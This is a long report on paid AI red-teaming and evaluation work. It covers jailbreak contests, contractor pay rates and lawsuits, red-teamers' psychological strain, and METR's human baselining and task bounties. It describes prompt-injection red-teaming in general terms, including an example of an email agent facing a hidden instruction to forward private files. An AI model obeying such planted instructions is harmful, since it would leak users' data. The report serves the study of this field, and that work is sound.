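Kameron Bettridge was already a security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment when he entered the spring 2025 contest. He was 23 when Forbes profiled him in 2026. He told the magazine that he had never fully supported AI and that at first he broke models because he enjoyed watching them fail. According to Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers*, he took on more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and made $10,000, which works out to about $10 per challenge. The Arena had run only 19 public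 competitions by November 2026, so Forbes must be counting individual targets within them.

Bettridge is evidently the contestant Croft calls Kameron "Clovis Mint", since the two share a first name and an employer. In the spring contest Clovis Mint tied for first place with 924 successful attacks and came fourth on speed. He had already won $9,483 of his total by late June 2025, so the following months added perhaps $500. He may have had less reason to compete because Gray Swan had hired him as a red-team engineer alongside his job at Blizzard. Croft reports that some former contestants now design the tasks that others try to break.

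The Arena led Bettridge to a second job in a field close to his first. Joey Melo's path was similar. He won a contest run by the security company Pangea in March 2025, and Pangea hired him to attack AI models full-time, as IT Brew's *Cybersecurity tester Joey Melo wants to break your AI with a prompt* (2025) reports. Melo had previously worked for two firms as a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their computer systems. He is now a principal security researcher at CrowdStrike, which bought Pangea later that year, according to SecurityWeek. Winning probably helped both men show that their skills carried over to AI, but their earlier jobs must have counted too.

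Valen Tagliabue is a better example of someone changing fields. He has a background in psychology and began attacking models in 2023, when he was on the team that won the first HackAPrompt and its prize of a little over $5,000. He also co-authored the paper that came out of the contest, Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues' *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). Few contestants get a publication this way, and it may have been worth more to him than his share of the money.

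In February 2025, Tagliabue became the first person to pass all eight levels of Anthropic's contest. HackAPrompt says he won over $23,000 there, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement. It lists a $10,000 prize for being first and gives no breakdown of the $55,000. HackAPrompt now presents him as a full-time red-teamer who helps leading AI companies. He has also spoken about the emotional strain of the work. Even if HackAPrompt's total of $28,000 is right, he earned it from two wins about two years apart, so he must have had other income until companies began paying him for his time.

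## Hourly contract red-teaming: Trajectory Labs and the data vendors

Two kinds of company hire red-teamers by the hour. Specialist firms such as Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs focus on the safety and security of AI systems. Data vendors such as Mercor and Handshake supply AI companies with human-written examples, ratings and other training data, and offer red-teaming as one service among many. In both cases the contractor works for the firm, whose client is usually the company that built the model.

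### A two-month contract at Trajectory Labs

In November 2025 Trajectory Labs, a startup that now recruits in Berkeley, was looking for contractors to attack a leading AI company's unreleased product. (A separate Toronto nonprofit with the same name runs a shared office for people in AI safety.) The startup's listing, *AI Red Teamer (Contract)*, appeared on a New Zealand effective altruism website and offered $50 to $80 an hour for full-time remote work from anywhere in the world. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, the contract would last two months. The two sites gave different deadlines, 18 and 28 November, perhaps because Trajectory Labs extended the first.

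Trajectory Labs required applicants to show that they could break or secure AI systems, had experience with prompt injection, model evaluation or the internals of language models, and could work independently. It also valued jailbreaks of leading models, published security research, significant bug bounties and earlier work for an AI company or safety organisation, but it required none of these and did not ask for a degree.

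Applicants filled out a form that took a few minutes, played *The Specification Game*, in which they had to jailbreak a leading model, and then had a 30-minute interview with the founders. A game like this suits people who learned the skill in contests or on their own, because it tests whether they can do the job, regardless of where they have worked.

Two months at 40 hours a week is about 347 hours, so the contract was worth between $17,300 and $27,700 before tax. That is good pay for an entry route into this field. Even the bottom rate is about $8,700 a month, well above the MATS stipend, though MATS also covers housing and meals.

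A full year at these rates would pay $104,000 to $166,000, but only if each contract began the day the last one ended. Someone who had a month without work after every two-month contract would work eight months of the year and earn $69,000 to $111,000. With two-month gaps, they would earn $52,000 to $83,000. Someone who got only this contract would have earned at most $27,700 from red-teaming that year. Contractors normally also have to pay for their own holidays, sick days and, in the United States, health insurance.

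Trajectory Labs did not offer to renew the contract. Besides pay, it promised mentorship from experienced security researchers and "strong references for future roles in AI safety". The reference would matter more than usual because the product was secret, so the contractor would not get the kind of public profile that Gray Swan gives its contestants.

### From contracts to salaried posts

Trajectory Labs' later contract, *AI Red Teamer*, was harder to get. Applicants now needed to have jailbroken leading models, which had only been an advantage in November, and to know Python and basic command-line skills. The listing described the pay as "competitive" instead of giving the earlier range of $50 to $80. Trajectory Labs also added jailbreaking competitions to the experience it valued. These changes improved an Arena contestant's chances and reduced those of a general security tester with no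 jailbreaks.

In this advertisement, Trajectory Labs calls itself a "stealth AI security startup". The AI-written description of *AI Red Teamer* on the EA Opportunities Board mistakenly says the firm is recruiting *for* a stealth startup, as if the startup were its client. The clients are AI companies, which Trajectory Labs does not name.

In 2026 the firm began recruiting for full-time posts in Berkeley. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Head of Evaluations, AI Red Teaming* offers $200,000 to $400,000 for someone to design tests of prompt injection and review the attacks that red-teamers submit. The board's *Tech Lead, AI Safety* offers $250,000 to $400,000 plus equity. The tech lead manages researchers and contractors, so the firm evidently still expects to use contract labour. A third listing, again called *AI Red Teamer*, makes the contractor's job a full-time post but states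 no salary. In a fourth, the board's *Expression of Interest*, Trajectory Labs invites applications from people who can build evaluations, training environments or training data.

The two jobs with published salaries involve designing the tests, building the software and checking other people's attacks. Both salaries start above what a contractor would earn in a full year at $80 an hour. The jobs also require engineering or management ability that two months of jailbreaking would not necessarily teach. A remote contractor outside the United States would have to move to California and get any visa required. Trajectory Labs does not say in these listings whether it gives former contractors preference.

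Automation is one likely reason for the difference in pay. OpenAI tested GPT-Red, its automated red-teamer, on an internal copy of a Gray Swan prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. A red-teaming firm has good reason to pay more for people who can build and supervise such systems than for people who write attacks by hand.

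### What other firms pay

The data vendors pay very different rates for work that sounds similar. Handshake, a careers network for students, moved into AI data in 2025. Its *Red Teaming Domain Expert* (2025) role was open to people with no technical background, despite the title. Handshake wanted good writers with creative experience or unusual interests, such as fan communities and gaming exploits. Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer* role requires a degree and at least five years' professional experience in a field such as cybersecurity, investigative journalism or the life sciences.

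Alignerr's *AI Red Team Tester* and Claru's *AI Safety Red Teamer* (2026) are similar hourly jobs. 10a Labs takes on students in Washington through the *Red Teaming Fellowship*, which is listed on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. The board also lists *AI Red Teamer, Frontier AI Safety*, a short contract for creative writers and technologists, without naming the employer.

| Employer | Date | Pay per hour | Hours and length | Main requirement |
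|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | November 2025 | $50–80 | Full-time, two months | Proven ability to break or secure AI systems |
| Handshake | November 2025 | $40–60 | 10–20 hours a week | Experience with several language models |
| Claru | January 2026 | $35–45 | Part-time | Ability to think like an attacker |
| Mercor | Undated | $70–84 | Flexible; may end early | Degree and five years' experience |
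| Alignerr | Undated | $15–75 | 10–40 hours a week | Security knowledge |
| Unnamed, on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board | Undated | $30–50 | 10–40 hours a week, four to six weeks | US citizenship |
| 10a Labs, on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board | Undated | $25–32.50 | Fellowship | Student status |

A post on the EA Forum offered $60 to $84 an hour, close to Mercor's range. Job titles are a poor guide to pay, since an "AI Safety Red Teamer" gets $35 to $45 at Claru and about twice that at Mercor. Mercor's higher rate is for people with five years in an earlier profession. Someone with neither a professional background nor a record of breaking models can expect closer to $25 to $60. Alignerr's range is too wide to plan around, and its lower end is below California's minimum wage for employees.

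The number of hours matters as much as the rate. The unnamed employer's contract could pay from $1,200, for four weeks at ten hours a week and the lowest rate, to $12,000. Mercor warns contractors that it may shorten a project or end it early. Handshake reports in a May 2026 advertisement, *AI Red Teamer, LLM Generalist*, that it pays about $60 million a month to more than 30,000 people, an average of just under $2,000 each. At $50 an hour, that is about 40 hours of work a month. The average covers all of Handshake's data workers, and red-teamers may earn more, but for most people this looks like a side income.

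10a Labs also has a salaried *AI Red Teamer* post at $70,000 to $90,000 a year. That is $34 to $43 an hour over a standard working year, less than Trajectory Labs' contract rate. But a contractor on $65 an hour who had a month's gap after every two months of work would also earn about $90,000 a year, with less security. The comparison depends on how many weeks of paid work the contractor is likely to find, which can't be worked out from the advertisements.

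### Does it count as safety work?

The EA Opportunities Board uses the label "direct high impact on an important cause" for both Trajectory Labs contracts, all four of the firm's 2026 listings, the 10a Labs fellowship and the unnamed employer's contract. It also uses it for *AI Red Team Analyst*, a part-time job at Alignerr much like the one that pays $15 to $75 an hour. The label covers both a student placement and a post paying up to $400,000, so it doesn't much help someone choose between them.

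The label is true of a particular contract only if the contractor finds a serious failure that others would have missed and the AI company then fixes it. Claru gives the clearest account of what happens to a finding. Red-teamers log each test in a set format, the log feeds the safety team's tracking system, and successful attacks get priority for fixing. 10a Labs says in *AI Red Teamer, Cyber* that its work helps engineering, safety and security teams at AI companies and large technology platforms keep up with new threats. Both accounts are plausible, but they come from companies that are recruiting, and an hourly contractor can rarely check them. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write that nobody outside the companies knows how many of the problems red-teamers find get fixed.

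Contractors also have little say over which failures they look for. Handshake's list for its generalist red-teamers includes biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are central concerns of AI safety, but also regulatory compliance and "over-companionship", meaning excessive attachment to a chatbot. Someone who takes the job to reduce catastrophic risk could spend months on other things. Gillespie and colleagues complain of the opposite, that much red-teaming addresses speculative existential risks when it should address harms people already suffer.

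The work may also help AI companies build more capable products. Trajectory Labs says it builds "RL environments", which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score. For example, a model might have to sort someone's email when one message contains a hidden instruction to forward private files. The environment can reward the model for sorting the mail and penalise it for obeying the instruction. A model trained this way should be harder to hijack. It is also easier to sell, even though it is no more intelligent, because customers have been wary of giving an agent access to their email.

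Some people in AI safety would call this a clear benefit, since companies will release agents anyway and secure ones are better. Others think that anything that speeds up deployment leaves less time to solve harder problems. Gillespie and colleagues point out that companies have strong commercial reasons to make their products well behaved, and that the first to do so could capture the market. If so, companies would probably pay for this work without encouragement from effective altruists.

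The data vendors are harder to defend as safety employers. Mercor describes its business as helping AI companies "train frontier models using human expertise". In its advertisement for red-teamers, Handshake says that AI companies use data-intensive training to "improve model capabilities" and predicts that spending on such data will grow three to five times in the next few years. Red-teaming is a small part of what these companies sell. Both also list hallucinations (a model's confident errors) among the failures their red-teamers should look for, which a company would want to fix in any product.

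One contractor probably makes little difference to a vendor with 30,000 workers, because the vendor can find someone else. This is some comfort to applicants worried about speeding up AI, but it is also a reason to doubt that they would have a "direct high impact" on safety.

Trajectory Labs' first contract fits the "AI safety" label better than most, because the client could still fix the product before launch. Nothing in the vendors' job advertisements supports the label. As with the 80,000 Hours job board, applicants can't rely on the category and have to find out who the client is and what it does with the results.

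### Secrecy and strain

Researchers know little about the people who do this work. Gillespie and colleagues, all four at Microsoft Research, say their essay is not based on a particular empirical study. They reason from how social media companies have treated content moderators, the people who review violent or abusive posts. The companies at first gave moderation to their own staff and later moved much of it to contractors, who had less security and poor access to mental health care. Gillespie and colleagues see signs of the same shift in red-teaming. Anthropic, for example, hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers for an early project and told them to "make the AI behave badly".

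The essay argues that outsourced red-teamers are likely to have weaker legal protection and few chances of promotion. Non-disclosure agreements may also keep workers from talking about their conditions. Employees are more secure, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment. The essay is useful as a list of risks, but it cannot show how often these problems occur.

Red-teaming is psychologically hard because testers have to think up disturbing material as well as see it. A tester may read up on an extremist group in order to imitate its members, or play someone who wants help abusing a child. Two red-teamers, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, described a "deep emotional toll" in the Boston Globe in January 2024, and Valen Tagliabue, the HackAPrompt winner, has also spoken of the strain.

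The most direct evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of people who handle harmful content for AI systems. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports AURA's main findings. Red-teamers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness and "moral injury", the guilt or shame from acting against one's own values. Those who were better at the job felt worse about themselves, because success meant having thought of something vile. One worker described the job as scarring their brain for money.

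Pendse and colleagues did not interview or survey any red-teamers, but argue by comparing them with actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators. Actors, for instance, sometimes take on a character's symptoms or have nightmares about the character's experiences. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment to answer the objection that a red-teamer knows there is nobody on the other end. Participants who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed physical signs of stress although they knew the learner was not real. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the learner communicated only by text.

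That experiment makes the concern more credible, but stress during a session is far from lasting harm, and when Anthropic measured the well-being of people in one of its early red-teaming projects, they felt positive about the work. The topics and the freedom to stop probably matter a great deal. A contractor who hides instructions in web pages to fool a shopping agent may never see anything upsetting, whereas Handshake's generalists agree to "regular and deliberate exposure" to violence, self-harm, sexual material and child safety scenarios.

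### Inside red teams in China

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, most of them for technology companies and universities. The researchers recruited them through social and professional networks and then through referrals. Fifteen were men, the average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience. The main interviews lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately and settled their differences by discussion.

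Only two participants worked for outside red-teaming firms, so the study is limited evidence about contractors in the United States or Europe. One said that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that the red team should let the "blue team", the defenders, win to avoid trouble later. The other said his team was testing weather-prediction software when it got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI. Managers had at first liked some of the team's fake disaster reports and thought of using them for publicity. But the defenders had no way to fix the flaw, and managers angrily ordered the attacks to stop when they understood how serious it was.

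Ren and colleagues attribute this to timing. Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after the software was built, and in four cases it came just before release, when a serious finding meant delay and expensive changes. In other organisations the work had become a formality. One expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four or five thousand forbidden terms. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. These cases also bear on the "direct high impact" label, because a good finding does the public little good if the client doesn't want to hear it.

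Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One participant said workers were responsible for their own mental health, and others relied on their colleagues. The red teams were often small and junior. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns.

The study also reports that managers gradually gave women the job of testing for AI-generated pornography, after men complained that it was affecting their health and sex lives. This comes mainly from one of the two women in the sample. Her account is detailed and there is no particular reason to doubt it, but it describes one company. Ren and colleagues generalize beyond it when they write that companies give such work disproportionately to women and other people with little authority.

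### Proposed remedies

Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers borrow habits from other professions. Actors "de-role" after a performance by doing something that separates them from the character. Similarly, a remote red-teamer could use one computer profile for attacks and another for everything else. War photographers learn their own early signs of trauma, such as drinking more or missing deadlines, so that they know when to stop. Pendse and colleagues also recommend that organisations offer group discussions after difficult work, varied assignments, and support staff who have been red-teamers themselves.

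A contractor on a two-month job may not have a group to talk to. Pendse and colleagues therefore propose a professional body covering many companies, modeled on SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. It could bargain for paid recovery time and arrange health insurance for people who move between projects. Performers qualify for SAG-AFTRA's health plan by earning about $27,540 or working more than 106 days. On earnings alone, a contractor who worked both months at Trajectory Labs' top rate would have just qualified, and one on the bottom rate would have fallen about $10,000 short.

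Pendse and colleagues also think red-teamers from different companies could meet to discuss how the work makes them feel, because non-disclosure agreements usually cover the flaws they find but may not cover their emotions. They may be right, but it depends on the wording of each agreement, so a contractor would be wise to check theirs before joining such a group.

Gillespie and colleagues list simpler measures that some companies already use: content warnings, breaks, and letting people opt out or choose their topics. They caution that offering a therapist is not enough, because workers may stay away if they fear for their jobs or have targets to meet. Low use of the service therefore doesn't show that workers didn't need it. They think contact with other red-teamers, friends and family may be among the most effective forms of support. They also doubt that automation will solve the problem,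 since it could make the remaining workers easier to overlook.

Ren and colleagues want companies to start red-teaming earlier, when they can still act on the results cheaply, and to study the people who will use the product. These changes would do more to make the work useful than to ease the strain on workers, although having their findings ignored is presumably part of that strain.

Employers have adopted some of this. Handshake's May 2026 advertisement has a long content warning and mentions "support resources" without describing them. In another listing for an *AI Red Teamer*, on the job site Teal, the more sensitive projects are optional and come with guidelines and wellness resources. OpenAI recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent in its paper on external testing. A warning is useful because it lets people decline the job, but it costs the employer nothing.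 Opting out is harder when there are few other projects, because a contractor who refuses the unpleasant work may have no hours that week.

### Contractors in court

In several lawsuits, plaintiffs argue that data vendors misclassify their workers as independent contractors. If the workers are employees, the vendors owe payroll taxes and may owe overtime and other benefits. The suits concern people who train AI systems in general, presumably including the vendors' red-teamers.

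Mercor was sued in a federal court in Texas on 8 May 2026 (*White v. Mercor.io Corporation*). The suit alleges that the company misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, a request that does not address whether the workers were misclassified (Morse 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). If the judge agrees, workers would probably have to bring their claims individually and in private, and few people would do that over a few weeks' pay.

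Surge AI, another vendor, faces a similar class action in California. Dzieza reports in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* that the complaint accuses Surge of closely controlling how and when its contractors work and of not paying them for the extensive training and tests required before a project. Dzieza, who investigated the industry two years earlier, writes that both problems were common then. Applicants for red-teaming jobs should ask whether the vendor pays for qualifying tests. An unpaid ten-hour test before a 40-hour project would cut a $50 hourly rate to an effective $40.

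Scale AI, Surge's larger rival, agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle similar claims while denying liability. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* attributes the settlement to California's strict law. To classify someone as a contractor there, a company must generally show that it does not control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent trade of the same kind. King & Siegel, a law firm that takes such cases, thinks Scale would have struggled to show the first two. A vendor that sells red-teaming would seem to have the same trouble with the second. The Texas case may be decided under a different test, and Scale's settlement does not establish that the vendors are breaking the law. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers Class Action Lawsuit* calls misclassification a "business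 model", but Clarkson represents workers in these disputes and is looking for more clients.

Mercor's contractors have also sued over their personal data. In April, Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that workers accused the company of collecting and exposing it. teiss' *Mercor faces class-action lawsuits after data breach exposes contractor information* describes a breach that affected thousands of contractors. The suits allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots from workers' computers. A red-teamer's leaked screenshots could show material that looks terrible out of context.

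Handshake has used ordinary employment for at least one related job, a full-time post reviewing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The job, *AI Model Policy Trainer, Mental Health (Seattle)*, paid $45 to $65 an hour, and the formal employer was a staffing company, TCWGlobal. Workers got overtime, health insurance that included mental health care, 13 paid holidays and an hour of leave for every 40 hours worked. The holidays and leave alone were worth roughly $7,000 to $10,000 a year. But workers had to be on site from eight to five, Monday to Friday, and they needed direct experience of supporting people with mental health problems.

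## METR: paid human baselines and task bounties

METR also pays contractors by the hour, but they do the same tasks as AI models instead of attacking the models. The nonprofit, formerly called ARC Evals, tests whether models could do dangerous things on their own, such as spreading copies of themselves or automating AI research. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

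METR has paid outside baseliners to attempt its tasks and offered bounties to people who write new ones. It needs outsiders partly because its staff, about 20 people in June 2025, is too small to time several skilled people on every task. Staff who wrote a task also can't give a fair time for it, since they know the solution.

### The baseliner's job

METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advertisement from around the start of 2025, gives the fullest public terms. It appeared on the New Zealand website that later carried Trajectory Labs' contract. METR wanted people skilled in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They could work part-time from anywhere, but METR expected each to work at least 16 hours by the end of January.

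Applicants first did a sample task, which METR expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours. METR paid them for it and judged them on the result, without asking for credentials. Even so, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of its baseliners went to one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience.

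Successful applicants then worked on tasks that METR also gives to AI agents. The tasks took anywhere from five minutes to eight hours or more. Baseliners generally had the same instructions and tools as the agent. They connected to METR's server and worked with a timer running, but could pause it for breaks. They could search the internet but not use a language model, because METR would then have been timing the person and the model together. A program could score most of the results. Sydney, the METR employee who wrote the advertisement, found the tasks "often pretty fun", partly because METR had removed some of the fiddly parts.

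The base rate was $100 an hour. Anyone who completed a task also earned $50 for each hour that baseliners took on average, and the fastest person earned a further $100 for each of those hours. Suppose two people finish a task in three and five hours, an average of four. The faster one gets $300 for the time, $200 for finishing and $400 for being fastest, a total of $900, or $300 an hour. The slower one gets $700, or $140 an hour. A third person who gives up after three hours gets $300. If nobody completed the task, METR split the bonus among everyone who had tried.

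The 16 hours paid $1,600 before bonuses, or $100 an hour. Trajectory Labs offered red-teamers less later that year, $50 to $80 an hour, but for two months of full-time work. Baselining for METR made more sense as a side job for an engineer who already had an income.

### Terms since 2025

METR may not be paying $100 an hour in late 2026. It still collects human data, and Matt Putz, a co-founder of ARENA, leads this work for its time-horizon measurements, according to his METR staff profile, *Matt Putz*. METR also still pays applicants for staff jobs to complete work tests and trials, according to its *Careers* page.

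Some baselining is now part of a more senior job. In 2026, METR advertised for a task development engineer to do baselining, write new tasks and check old ones. METR asked for several years of software engineering on complex projects and experience building hard AI evaluations, neither of which a talented amateur would have needed to pass the 2025 sample task.

Pay has fallen in at least one other METR project. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that pays software developers to do some of their work with AI and some without. METR cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, and the researchers believe this changed who took part. The cut shows that METR's rates can change a lot between projects, but not what METR now pays for baselines, because the study wasn't recruiting baseliners.

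The data vendors have also started to sell baselining. In June 2026 a job site listed Mercor's *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks*, for an unnamed client, at $82.50 per task. A hackajob listing, apparently for the same job, requires strong practical experience in at least one area such as pretraining, reinforcement learning or model architecture. Each contractor gets one attempt at a task and signs a non-disclosure agreement. If the payment is per task, an eight-hour task would pay about $10 an hour, which few machine-learning engineers would accept. The first site may have mislabelled an hourly rate, since $82.50 is within the range Mercor pays red-teamers. Applicants should confirm the rate before starting.

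### Writing tasks for a bounty

The task bounty paid people to write the tests. METR's *Bounty* gives the terms as of February 2024, and METR moved the current terms to a separate guide a month later. METR gave people a one-in-ten chance of $200, worth $20 on average, for an idea it developed further. It paid $200 for a good written specification and much more for a finished task.

METR wanted tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, preferably at least six, and in some cases over 20. As a rough test, hiring a contractor to do the task should cost at least $1,000. Ideally, an agent could do most of the work by writing code or typing commands, and nobody had posted the solution online, since a model might then have memorised it during training. METR preferred tasks made difficult by ordinary problems, such as messy data and software that won't install, to tasks made difficult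 by one clever puzzle.

One of its examples was to build a small web application for playing an obscure, complicated variant of a well-known board game. Players had already found the ambiguities in the rules, and METR could make the task easier by dropping the graphics or harder by adding an undo button. Scoring was more awkward because someone had to check that the application handled every unusual position correctly.

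A finished submission included code to set up a virtual computer for the task, a step-by-step solution, a scoring guide and at least five sample answers of varying quality. The author also had to find someone else to do the task from the instructions alone, logging their progress every half hour, and agree with them how to split the money. METR warned that testing would be a substantial part of the work, because a bug or an accidental shortcut could make an agent's result meaningless.

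The base price was three times the estimated cost of paying a person to do the task. If an engineer on $100 an hour would need ten hours, METR would pay $3,000, or perhaps $4,500 if the task covered an ability that METR's other tasks didn't. An author who paid the tester $100 an hour for those ten hours would keep $2,000 of the $3,000, and would have to do everything else within 20 hours to match a baseliner's base rate. METR named the price when it approved the specification, so the author knew it before doing most of the work.

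METR also ran a smaller bounty for codebases with extremely tricky bugs. It paid $60 an hour for putting the code into METR's format or $200 per example, whichever was more, and expected to want only 10 to 30 examples.

METR presented the task bounty partly as a way to find staff. It offered contributors an acknowledgement in its paper, possible co-authorship for those who built tasks, and perhaps a faster application process. In June 2025 METR still listed the bounty among its open roles and said it might consider especially strong contributors for full-time jobs. Its research engineers earned $158,000 to $276,000 at the time.

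It is hard to judge how useful the bounty work was as a route into a full-time job, because METR did not say how many contributors it had hired. The closest evidence is METR's report in December 2023 that many of its research assistants from earlier that year had become full-time researchers. The assistants also designed and built tasks, but they were full-time staff whom METR could watch at work for months. Bounty contributors had less contact with METR and had to keep their tasks off the public web, so they could not show another employer exactly what they had built.

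### From human times to a time horizon

The contractors' work feeds into METR's best-known measurement, the "50%-task-completion time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it as the time skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon fails about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, but when it succeeds it may finish in minutes.

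Many of the tasks come from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, some of them from outside contributors. METR's 2025 paper on HCAST reports 563 human attempts totalling more than 1,500 hours. Together, the participants worked fewer hours than one full-time employee does in a year.

To see how the calculation works, suppose three people attempt a task. One succeeds in an hour, another succeeds in four hours, and the third fails. METR leaves out the failure and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people, this is the square root of one time multiplied by the other, so the task counts as two hours long. METR then has an AI agent attempt the task six times, does the same for the other tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

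p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR looks for the values of h and b that best match the agent's successes and failures. If h comes out at two hours and b at 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

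GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but its actual results on tasks around that length are uneven. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

If the human times were all 20% too short, every model's horizon would also be 20% too short. The ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same, and so would METR's estimate of how fast horizons are doubling. An error distorts the doubling time only if it is proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones, or vice versa.

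### Doubts about the human times

A small amount of contract work has been very influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly reposting METR's chart of rising horizons, often to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

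In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), someone who wrote a task for HCAST doubts its human completion times. The contributor points out that baseliners could drop a task when they were getting nowhere, and had an incentive to do so. METR also mostly stopped them at eight hours. Since METR averages only the successful attempts, slow ones tend to be left out. The contributor imagines one task that takes people one to ten hours and another that takes one to 100. With an eight-hour limit, both would get about the same baseline, because METR would only see the people who finished in time.

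The contributor trusted METR's estimates for tasks without a successful baseline even less. Nobody had managed to baseline the contributor's own task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by the tester. The contributor had recruited that tester, and both earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor writes that they had been honest, but that the arrangement invited others to exaggerate. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task as taking 18 hours and the hard version as taking 10.

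These problems made surprisingly little difference when the contributor repeated METR's analysis using only tasks with measured times. The trend still pointed to AI doing month-long tasks by 2030, or by 2028 based only on models since GPT-4o. Using only tasks METR believed were fully private moved the dates to 2039 and 2032, though the contributor suspected the smaller sample might explain this. METR also had to trust contributors not to reuse their ideas elsewhere.

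The contributor concludes that the biases make AI look more capable than it is, and that readers can therefore treat METR's results as an upper bound. The first criticism implies the opposite, because losing the slow human attempts would make METR's tasks, and so the models' horizons, look shorter than they are. Exaggerated estimates would make them look longer, as would baseliners' unfamiliarity with the work, since METR says its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project.

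In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated some of these effects. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is good evidence that the contributor was right about the direction of the first bias and that this bias matters little for the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger baseliners. That could distort the doubling time, because the harder tasks would look shorter than if the people who did the easy ones had done them.

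Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises the separate problem that human time may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour. Beyond that range, difficulty rises steadily with human time. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Better baselines wouldn't fix this, because even perfectly accurate times could have the same relationship to difficulty.

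METR has conceded part of the criticism about long tasks. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR plays down its figures for human success rates because baseliners had poor incentives to finish long tasks. The essay argues for using the figures anyway, because requiring 50% success from models at every task length is a poor comparison if people succeed less often as tasks get longer.

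METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest, although the contributor had trusted the estimates least.

The weakness at the top of the range soon made estimates for new models less reliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributed the noise to the shortage of very long tasks and the use of guessed human times. The results also depended more on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. By May, METR was warning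 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had.

### Demand for baseliners as tasks get longer

METR had new tasks by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would pass 100 hours around June 2027. A person working 40 hours a week would need two and a half weeks to attempt a task that long.

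Baselines like that are expensive. Under METR's early 2025 terms, three successful attempts at a four-hour task would cost $2,200 with bonuses. Three at a 27-hour task would cost almost $15,000, and METR would also have to pay for the failed attempts. A longer task creates more paid hours for baseliners, but it also gives METR more reason to estimate the time instead, as it did for 26 of its 31 long tasks in January. The total amount of paid work could rise or fall as a result.

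The people who do get the work will probably need more skill. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. If most baseliners fail a task, METR learns little about how long it takes and needs more skilled people. A general software engineer who could finish a two-hour task in 2025 may not be able to finish one of the new tasks.

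Baseliners also have to work without AI, which fewer engineers are willing to do. Becker and colleagues saw a significant increase in developers who declined to join their study for this reason. An engineer who relies on AI every day may also have become slower without it. If METR used that engineer's time as a baseline, the task would look longer and the models that completed it would look more capable. Someone who still programs well without AI has an advantage in this work that they would not have in most software jobs.

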